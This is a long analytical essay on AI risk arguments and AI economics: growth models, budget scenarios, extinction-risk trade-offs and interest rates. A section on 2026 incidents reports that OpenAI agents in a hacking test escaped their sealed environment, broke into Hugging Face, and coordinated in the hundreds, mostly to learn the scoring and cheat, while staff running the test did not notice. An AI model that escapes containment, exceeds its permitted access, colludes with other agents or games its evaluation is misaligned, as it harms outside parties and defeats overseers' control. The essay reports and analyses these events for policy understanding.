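In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is like a new species that people must learn to live with. They expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when laboratories invent it quickly, especially where mistakes could kill people. They also argue that an intelligent system has no power until somebody connects it to something like a bank account or a power station. People can limit what AI may access, monitor it and shut it off, as they do with other dangerous machines, even if its goals are wrong. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

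Narayanan and Kapoor therefore mostly doubt the third and fourth steps. They would rather prepare society to withstand many kinds of AI failure than confine AI to a few closely guarded laboratories, which could dangerously concentrate power. Their advice to prepare society is the most useful for planners, because better cyber defences and disease surveillance would help whether the attacker were a person or a machine.

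Slow adoption protects the public only from AI systems that aren't used until customers adopt them. An AI company uses its newest models for its own research before anyone else can adopt them, and those models already have access to large amounts of computing power. Competition could also push companies to remove controls that slow their systems down. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would therefore require companies to keep strong controls on their own research, where speed is most valuable to them.

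Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt the first step. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn from text, lack a good model of the physical world and cannot plan well. He also argues that people seek dominance because they evolved to, and that engineers need not build that drive into a machine. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require such a drive, though, since a system could seek power because power helps with its task.

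Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are too unreliable to become generally intelligent without new ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed METR's easiest tasks, which supports his view, but the tournament's mathematics results count against it. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Marcus predicting in December 2024 that AGI would come in "perhaps 10 or 20 years", which would be between 2034 and 2044. Most of that range falls after the decade covered by Hubinger's estimate, which ends in 2036, but all of it is well before Carlsmith's deadline of 2070. Doubts about current methods are a good reason to expect AGI to take longer, but they are only weak evidence that AI will be safe when it arrives.

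Sarma and colleagues identify three questions behind most of these disputes: whether present methods can reach AGI, how fast society will change in response, and how fast AI will improve after reaching AGI.

### What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. SMARTmania reports that the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat. Insider.gr adds that the staff running the test did not know the attack was happening, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

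For the first step, the incidents show that AIs working in large groups can already carry out real attacks. But a computer can check whether a hack worked, and AI may still be much weaker at tasks whose results are harder to check.

The evidence on goals is more troubling. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company even though OpenAI did not want them to. But they were taking a hacking test, where attacking computers was part of the task, and they seem to have been aiming for a good score, which is very different from seeking power over people. Their behaviour still supports Carlsmith's reasoning about means, because a harmless-sounding goal was enough to lead them to break into a company.

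The agents gained access to systems that were off limits, but the investigators' findings do not show that they gained lasting power. Carlsmith's threshold for high-impact power-seeking is a trillion dollars of damage, and these incidents caused far less. However, hundreds of agents cooperated, which weakens one hope about the third step, that many separate AI systems would keep each other in check.

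Both sides can cite the incident as evidence on whether people can correct AI failures. A sealed test environment is the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and this one failed without the people in charge noticing. But people did find out, investigators could read the agents' messages, and companies can repair a faulty test. Superintelligent systems might hide their plans better. A Bloomberg analyst quoted by Insider.gr says that OpenAI calls its latest model safer than earlier ones, but that the model may also be less transparent.

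AI Impacts' respondents gave their estimates in December 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in late spring 2026, both before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Hubinger and Hinton gave their 10 percent figures afterwards.

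## Economic forecasts from small productivity gains to explosive growth

Economic forecasts for AI range from a productivity gain of less than 1 percent over a decade to output growing by 30 percent or more a year. The low forecasts treat AI as a tool that makes some existing work cheaper. The high ones assume that AI can replace workers and researchers, so a growing economy can expand its workforce by building more AI systems.

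### The case for a small gain

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, measures AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined:

TFP gain = share of GDP in the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP become 10 percent cheaper, for example, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5 percent fewer resources. Acemoglu's inputs are:

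1. AI could do or greatly speed up about 20 percent of the economy's tasks.
2. Companies will find it profitable to use AI on about 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent.
3. AI saves about 27 percent of the labour cost of a task, the average from two studies of people at work. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14 percent.

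Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14 percent gives a gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowers the figure because the studies covered tasks that are easy to learn, and AI will probably help less with harder ones. His final estimate is less than 0.55 percent, according to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026).

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same formula with different inputs. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and estimates a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The 2035 figure is nearly three times Acemoglu's for the first decade, but still less than 0.2 percent a year.

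Critics mostly accept the arithmetic in Acemoglu's paper but object to what it leaves out. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the paper claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but excludes the most important ones.

One omission from Acemoglu's estimate is future improvement in AI. His inputs are based on early chatbots, and stronger systems would raise all of them. If the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks that are profitable to automate and the cost saving each doubled, the productivity gain would be eight times larger, or about 5 percent. Spread over ten years, that would still add only half a percentage point a year to growth.

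The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new tasks like treating a disease that nobody could treat before. Acemoglu answers that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, could raise GDP while leaving people worse off.

The most important effect Acemoglu leaves out is faster research, because he doesn't expect AI to transform science within ten years. The high forecasts depend on AI speeding up discovery, which would raise output year after year, whereas making a task cheaper raises it only once.

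### How growth could become explosive

In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) explains why the number of people limits how fast a rich economy can grow. A new computer makes one worker more productive, but a new idea can help everyone at once, so living standards depend on the total stock of ideas. Because people find these ideas, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of people looking for them increases. A country can't use its extra output to buy more people, as it can to buy more computers.

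If AI and robots could do any job, it could buy the equivalent. Output would pay for more chips and machines, the machines would do more work, and part of the extra output would pay for more machines. The growth rate would then be:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

Replacing workers with machines is not enough by itself to produce explosive growth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put the value of American capital at about 3.5 times annual GDP, so each dollar of capital produces about 29 cents of output a year. If machines did all the work at that rate, with 20 percent of output reinvested and 5 percent of capital wearing out each year, the economy would grow by less than 1 percent a year. If each dollar of capital instead produced a dollar of output a year and owners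 reinvested 35 percent of it, annual growth would be 30 percent, the usual threshold for "explosive", and the economy would double in less than three years.

AI systems that do research would add a second feedback loop. If their discoveries made each machine 10 percent more productive every year, growth in this example would rise from 30 percent in the first year to about 34 percent in the second and 37 percent in the third. The growth rate would keep rising until the economy reached a physical limit.

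Three models are especially influential, and each depends on a different assumption:

- **Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019)** ask whether automation is ever complete. If people always have to do some essential tasks, growth can stay steady even as machines take over more and more of the rest. If machines do everything, including research, growth can accelerate without limit.
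- **Tom Davidson (2023)**, whose model also forecasts takeoff speeds, needs an estimate of how much more computing power it takes to go from AI that does a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that does all of them. A small difference gives a sudden acceleration.
- **Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024)** rank tasks by complexity and let AI work its way up. If there is a most complex task that people can do, AI eventually reaches it, and wages collapse. If human work has no such upper limit, wages can keep rising.

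### Weak links

All three models have to include tasks that machines can't yet do. These tasks limit growth across the whole economy, much as Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research. Economists call them weak links, or bottlenecks. For example, a hospital with instant, free diagnosis still needs nurses and operating theatres.

The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the economy swaps one task for another, determines how much the tasks AI can't do hold back growth. At an elasticity of 0.5, when the relative price of a task falls 10 percent, people use only about 5 percent more of it. At zero, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. The table shows how many times larger output becomes if AI does some tasks for free and all the displaced workers move to the remaining ones. It ignores capital for simplicity.

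| Share of tasks AI does for free | Output, elasticity of 0 | Output, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Even infinitely productive AI in half of all tasks would raise output only two- to fourfold, and then the gains would stop. Growth of 30 percent a year for a decade would raise output 14-fold. To achieve that, AI would have to take over about 73 percent of all tasks if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and 93 percent if it is zero. Automating the last tasks raises output by far the most. Weak links, the tasks AI can't yet do, are therefore a good reason to expect explosive growth to come late, but they don't rule it out if AI and robots eventually do nearly everything.

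With an elasticity above 1, weak links would hardly matter. People could use more of whatever had become free and less of everything else, so a single free task could in theory allow unlimited output. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5 but report published estimates both above and below 1. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume a value below 0.5.

The history of computing suggests that the elasticity is low. Jones points out that computers have become much cheaper and more numerous, yet the share of American GDP spent on them fell from about 3 percent to 2 percent over the past 25 years. If computing could easily replace other things, people should have spent a larger share of their income on it as its price fell.

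American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them moved growth away from the trend for long. Jones thinks one reason is that new ideas keep getting harder to find, so each great invention only makes up for the fading effect of the last. AI might also do no more than keep growth on trend. But unlike earlier inventions, it could automate the search for ideas, so he expects it to change the economy profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five.

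### The Anthropic Institute's three cases

Korinek and colleagues built their model to show what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by 2030. They do not assign probabilities to the model's three cases.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
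| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the model in September 2026. Anthropic has an interest in what people expect from AI, but it isn't obvious which result would suit it best, since dramatic forecasts attract investors but also regulators. Korinek and colleagues say the views are their own. They took one of the model's starting values from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude at work.

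The TFP figures come from nearly the same formula as Acemoglu's. The modest case gives about the same gain as his first calculation, but by 2030 rather than over ten years. Much of the gap between the forecast of Acemoglu, a leading sceptic, and 15 percent growth therefore comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, and how much it saves. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of economists and other experts expected AI to assist with 18 percent of working hours by 2030. That share falls between the substantial and extreme cases, although AI can assist with an hour of work without saving much of it.

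GDP rises much more than TFP in the extreme case because the capital stock also grows, to 56 percent above its level without AI. Since capital is worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, this extra capital would cost about two years of GDP, and the country would have to build it in three and a half years. Wells puts big technology companies' expected spending on AI in 2026 at $650 billion or more, which is only about 2 percent of American GDP.

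Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They defend the assumption by arguing that investors worldwide can finance computing equipment, which takes only a year or two to build. When they made capital slower to respond, the extreme case's GDP gain fell from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage went from 10 percent above its level without AI to 9 percent below it. Growth of 15 percent by 2030 therefore looks unlikely even if AI becomes as capable as the extreme case assumes.

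Other simplifications could make the model's figures too low. It leaves out advances in robotics, and faster research adds almost nothing. In the extreme case, the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI, because AI adds to research spending only by making the economy larger, and the resulting discoveries take decades to build up. The model also omits much of the feedback from AI research to better AI, so it cannot produce the kind of explosion Davidson describes. Korinek and colleagues call its research effects a likely lower bound.

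In the extreme case, wages in cognitive jobs would fall even though the country became much richer. The model counts managers, professionals, and sales and office staff as cognitive workers, who make up 62 percent of employment. Their wages end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher because those workers are now relatively scarce. Total income from work barely changes, and income from capital rises by 81 percent. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government would have to transfer about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers to make up for their losses, close to what it spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

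They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial case, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI. Opinions varied widely. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time on a task suited to it, while 49 percent thought it would cut the time at least in half.

### What AI could do to the American budget

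A finance ministry needs to know how much of any new growth would reach the government. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) added four AI scenarios to the 30-year projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the federal budget. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper, without peer review.

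The Congressional Budget Office expects business total factor productivity to grow by 1.1 percent a year, including a boost of 0.1 points from AI over the next decade. It projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. The scenarios add further effects from AI and assume that Congress does not respond.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Unemployment | Share of people in the labour force | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
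|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | None | No change | No change | | 175% of GDP |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | No change | No change | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | No change | No change | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | +1 point | −1 point | The richest fifth | About 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | +2 points | −4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

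Debt still rises from today's level in every scenario. The last scenario has twice the extra growth of the two before it but leaves debt no lower, because the government taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. Dynan and colleagues assume that the new capital income is taxed at 15 percent, compared with an average of about 26 percent on all income of the richest fifth. If the same gains went to both capital and labour, debt would fall to about 81 percent of GDP. How the country taxes AI's profits could therefore matter as much to the budget as a doubling of AI's effect on growth.

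Even these improvements may be overstated. In the first scenario, debt is 39 points lower than the CBO projects, with 30 of those points coming from government spending growing more slowly than the economy and only 2 from higher tax revenue as a share of GDP. Retired people's pensions, for example, rise with prices and would fall further behind wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let spending fall this way, since they have kept most spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades. The calculations also assume that job losses do not reduce GDP, because longer hours, better skills or more machines make up for the missing workers.

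None of the scenarios comes close to explosive growth. In Capital Wins, GDP is 35 percent larger after thirty years, about the same gain that the Anthropic Institute's extreme case reaches by 2030. Some technologists expect much more. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), quotes Elon Musk predicting double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. Such growth would quickly shrink the debt relative to GDP, but FAI advises against relying on it. AI might mainly provide cheap or free services that people enjoy but that hardly appear in GDP, and a government can't tax that benefit to pay for pensions.

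### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

Official statistics show healthy productivity growth but no clear break with the recent past. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that American output per hour rose 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) leads with the annualised rate for the third quarter alone, but a single quarter's figure is unreliable, and the bureau has just revised its second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

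Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. But the recent period starts three years before ChatGPT's release, and the latest annual figure is slightly below the period's average. Workers' share of output fell to 53 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Korinek and colleagues expect automation to lower this share, but it had been falling for decades before companies adopted generative AI.

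Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, sees the first signs of a larger effect. Wells reports that Brynjolfsson estimated American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the rate of the past decade. The official figure, published a few weeks later, was 2.2 percent. GDP is also an unclear guide, because building data centres raises it before anyone uses them productively. Wells attributes nearly 92 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment.

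In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, just under 70 percent said their firms used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity and more than 90 percent reported none on employment. Controlled experiments have found much larger gains. When the MIT economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 graduates, those with ChatGPT finished in 40 percent less time and did better work.

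The two findings can both be right. Drafting a report faster does not make a firm more productive if the report then waits a week for approval. Brynjolfsson argues that firms spend $9 or $10 on training staff and reorganising work for every dollar they spend on new technology. Little of this counts as output at first, so measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern he calls the productivity J-curve. The J-curve would explain the executives' answers, but so would AI never having a large effect. Only later data can show which explanation is right.

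Current figures can't rule out any of the Anthropic Institute's three cases, because they all give nearly the same GDP until mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to recent American growth to see what would count as a break with the past. Annualised growth of 5 percent in one quarter of 2026 or 2027 would be within the normal range, but 10 percent would be far outside it. AI would be a plausible cause of 10 percent growth if the country was not recovering from a recession, war or epidemic.

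An earlier forecast of this kind failed. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would lift American growth above 3.5 percent a year. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021. FAI attributes the 2004 growth to a housing bubble and the 2021 growth to the recovery from the pandemic.

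## Weighing faster growth against the chance of extinction

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of American output per person since 1870, with four possible paths to 2050. In one, output rises rapidly without limit, and in another it falls to zero because humanity goes extinct. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr, makes very different claims for the four paths.

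| Line | What happens | What Wynne and Derr claim for it |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Output per person keeps growing by about 1.9 percent a year | AI is the latest of many technologies that sustain the usual rate |
| Trend with AI | Productivity grows slightly faster for ten years | More reasonable than either extreme |
| Benign singularity | AI learns to produce everything, and scarcity ends | Hypothetical, with "little empirical evidence" |
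| Extinction | AI turns on people, and GDP falls to zero | Hypothetical, with equally little evidence, though some scientists take it seriously |

The article assumes AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range with a median of 1.5 points. The line in its chart seems to use 0.2 points, for growth of 2.1 percent a year. With either figure, output per person in 2050 would be only 2 or 3 percent, or a few thousand dollars, above trend.

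Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, objects in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the two extreme lines rest on no model, regression or even spreadsheet. He thinks a central bank lends such stories credibility by drawing them next to 150 years of data. He is right that the lines have no such basis, although economists do have models in which growth becomes explosive. The chart also gives no probabilities, so readers cannot use it to decide how much risk of the worst outcome to accept for a chance of the best.

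### How much risk faster growth is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) turns that decision into a calculation. A society can either stay safe at its present standard of living or use an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. The society can switch the AI off at any time and keep the gains. Jones made up the 1 percent figure for illustration.

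The society should keep going as long as:

growth rate ≥ yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life today is worth about 6 years of consumption. A 1 percent chance of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. At a 2 percent chance the loss would be 12 percent, and the society should never switch the AI on.

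As people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption. With a 1 percent risk of extinction, they should stop pursuing faster growth when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | Years of using the AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
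|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | As much as the last doubling | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Suppose well-being today is 6 and death is 0. With logarithmic utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption raises well-being to 10. A two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of death average about 6.7, so the gamble is better than staying at 6. When γ is 2, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above 7, and the same gamble averages at most 4.7. In his talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones said he learned from the one-in-three result that his own preferences were not logarithmic, because he would never take such a chance.

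A second version of the model, which is closer to the real choice, assumes that consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and that using AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
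| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than 10 percent growth does, because well-being has an upper limit and ordinary growth already moves people towards it. This limit doesn't apply to the benefit of living longer. Jones assumes that AI could double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At his discount rate, this makes the future worth a third more, which by itself justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction. People who would refuse to risk their lives for money might accept some risk of death from AI if it reduced their risk of dying from other causes.

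That conclusion depends on AI being the only way to get the longer lives, and on having to decide now. If ordinary medicine would eventually cure the same diseases, or a delay would make AI safer, the acceptable risk falls. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk cannot be lowered further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause to his model. After an error in its code was corrected in 2025, the extended model showed that some pause was the best choice in certain cases.

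### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much would be worth spending to make it less dangerous. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a safer road or cleaner air is worth the cost. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, which is roughly the figure American agencies use.

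If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that comes to around 5 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

Safety spending may not remove the whole risk, however. In Jones's baseline case, the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1 percent, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. The optimal spending in his model is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

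| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

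These recommendations look too high given Jones's own figures. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and he values removing that half at about 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would total 158 percent of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that half. The likely cause is that the equations compare the benefits with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years. Counting all ten years reduces the recommendation to zero in every row except the last, where it is about 5 percent.

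In the corrected model, spending is still worthwhile if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent and the other baseline assumptions are unchanged. At a risk of 5 percent, the optimal amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. How much to spend therefore depends mainly on whether the risk over the next decade is closer to 1 percent or 5 percent, and forecasters' estimates differ by far more than that.

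A smaller programme is easier to defend. In his talk Jones proposed spending $100 billion a year on safety, or 0.3 percent of GDP, and guessed that companies now spend about $1 billion. Ten years at the higher rate would cost each American about $3,000. At $10 million a life, the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. A government could reasonably believe that the first serious spending would achieve this, though nobody has measured how much any amount would lower the risk.

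Shulman and Thornley likewise find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations. But the $10 million figure comes from small risks to individuals, who expect their families and country to outlive them. It may be a poor guide to what people would pay to prevent everyone from dying at once.

### What interest rates might reveal

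If investors expected either of the Dallas Fed's extreme lines, they should already be behaving differently. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look for signs of this in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In their simplest model:

real rate = impatience + γ × growth + yearly chance of extinction

People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon. In either case they would lend only at a higher rate, so expectations of either abundance or extinction should raise interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because abundance might raise them while extinction would lower them.

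Suppose impatience is 1 percent and γ is 1. Ordinary growth of 1 percent a year then gives a real interest rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent, or 61 percent if γ is 2. With ordinary growth, γ of 1 and a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction, the rate is 7 percent.

Actual interest rates are far below those in the explosive cases. On 23 November 2026, inflation-protected American government bonds yielded 2.78 percent a year after inflation over ten years and 3.19 percent over thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026) on the German financial site aktiencheck.de. Subtracting 1 percentage point for impatience from the ten-year rate leaves about 1.8 percent a year for growth and extinction risk together, and ordinary growth could account for all of it.

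Interest rates suggest that investors do not regard explosive growth or extinction as near certain, but they are a much weaker test of smaller probabilities. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, the figure Hinton called reasonable, should add only about one percentage point to the ten-year rate. A 10 percent chance that repayment would be worthless to the lender within thirty years should add only about 0.35 percentage points to the thirty-year rate. Changes in central bank policy can easily hide an effect of that size.

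When Chow and colleagues first made this argument in January 2023, they concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen a great deal. Richter (2026) reports in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* that the thirty-year real yield rose from −0.6 percent at the end of 2021 to 2.91 percent in July 2026, its highest since the US Treasury reintroduced thirty-year inflation-protected bonds in 2010. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that the Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds in November at 2.903 percent, the highest auction yield since 2002.

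Factors other than AI can explain the rise. Richter attributes it to fears of inflation and new government debt, and says the 2021 yield was so low because the Federal Reserve had bought a large share of these bonds. The ten-year real yield jumped by a quarter of a point in four trading days in November, which aktiencheck.de attributed to expectations of a stricter Federal Reserve.

A better test is whether interest rates move when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

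This is the opposite of what the simple model predicts for investors who expect either explosive growth or extinction. Taken literally, it means that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi think other explanations are possible, and economists have proposed several:

- Most of the gains may go to people who own shares in AI companies, while the people whose saving sets bond rates expect to lose. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
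- AI could make government debt safer by raising future tax revenue. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers this as another way to read the falling yields.
- People may save more if AI makes growth less predictable. If γ is 2, uncertainty of ten percentage points (one standard deviation) around expected growth lowers the real rate by two points.
- New or better products could keep extra money valuable even to very rich people. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), argues that people would then save more for the future. Chow and colleagues accept that new products could break the link with growth, but extinction risk would still raise rates.

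Maresca's own work shows how much interest rates depend on who gets the gains from AI. An earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumed that richer households would control more of the AI workforce. In its model, households competed to build wealth beforehand, which pushed interest rates up. Andrews and Farboodi also cite Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the evidence does not rule out others.

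### Who bears the risk and who gains

In Jones's models, everyone gets the same growth and faces the same risk. Extinction would indeed affect everyone, but the gains from growth could be very unequal. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme case, owners of capital become much richer while wages in cognitive jobs fall, so an office worker would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else but might earn less than before.

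Even if everyone's consumption grew equally fast, people would disagree about when to stop using the AI. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, someone who consumes the American average would want to use it for 4.5 years. Someone on half the average would want about 11 years, with a total extinction risk of 11 percent, because extra consumption is worth more to her, while someone on twice the average would never switch it on. A government that calculates for the average citizen hides this disagreement, and people in other countries bear the risk without any say.

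Companies weigh growth against risk differently because they keep much of the profit from a faster system, while the rest of the world bears most of the danger. Jones describes a race in which the head of each company reasons that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because rivals would continue. He suggests a tax on AI chips of perhaps ten times their price. The revenue would go to safety research, and outside inspectors would check that other countries charge the tax too.

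Giving more weight to future generations can either raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ at 2 and AI making unlimited consumption possible, Jones finds that it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation lives longer and the population grows faster, making total well-being enormous. Anyone who cares more about whether humanity survives than about the number of future lives would reject that result.

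The models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. The two are the same for a person who cares only about her own survival, but if 10 percent die, the survivors can rebuild and have children. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse for this reason, and that counting the difference could lower the risk a society should accept.

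## How government scenario teams build superintelligence into their work

Jones's calculations depend on the chance of extinction, and forecasters' estimates of it differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Government scenario teams try to plan without such an estimate by asking how a policy would fare in several different futures. The British government has published its scenarios, including Take-Off, and the method it used to develop them.

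### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first set quickly in 2023, for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held that November. It published them much later, as GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The team consulted more than 70 experts and worked as follows:

1. Choose the critical uncertainties, meaning factors that strongly shape the future and whose outcome nobody knows. The team chose five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.
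2. Give each uncertainty two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030.
3. Combine them. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 2^5 = 32 possible futures.
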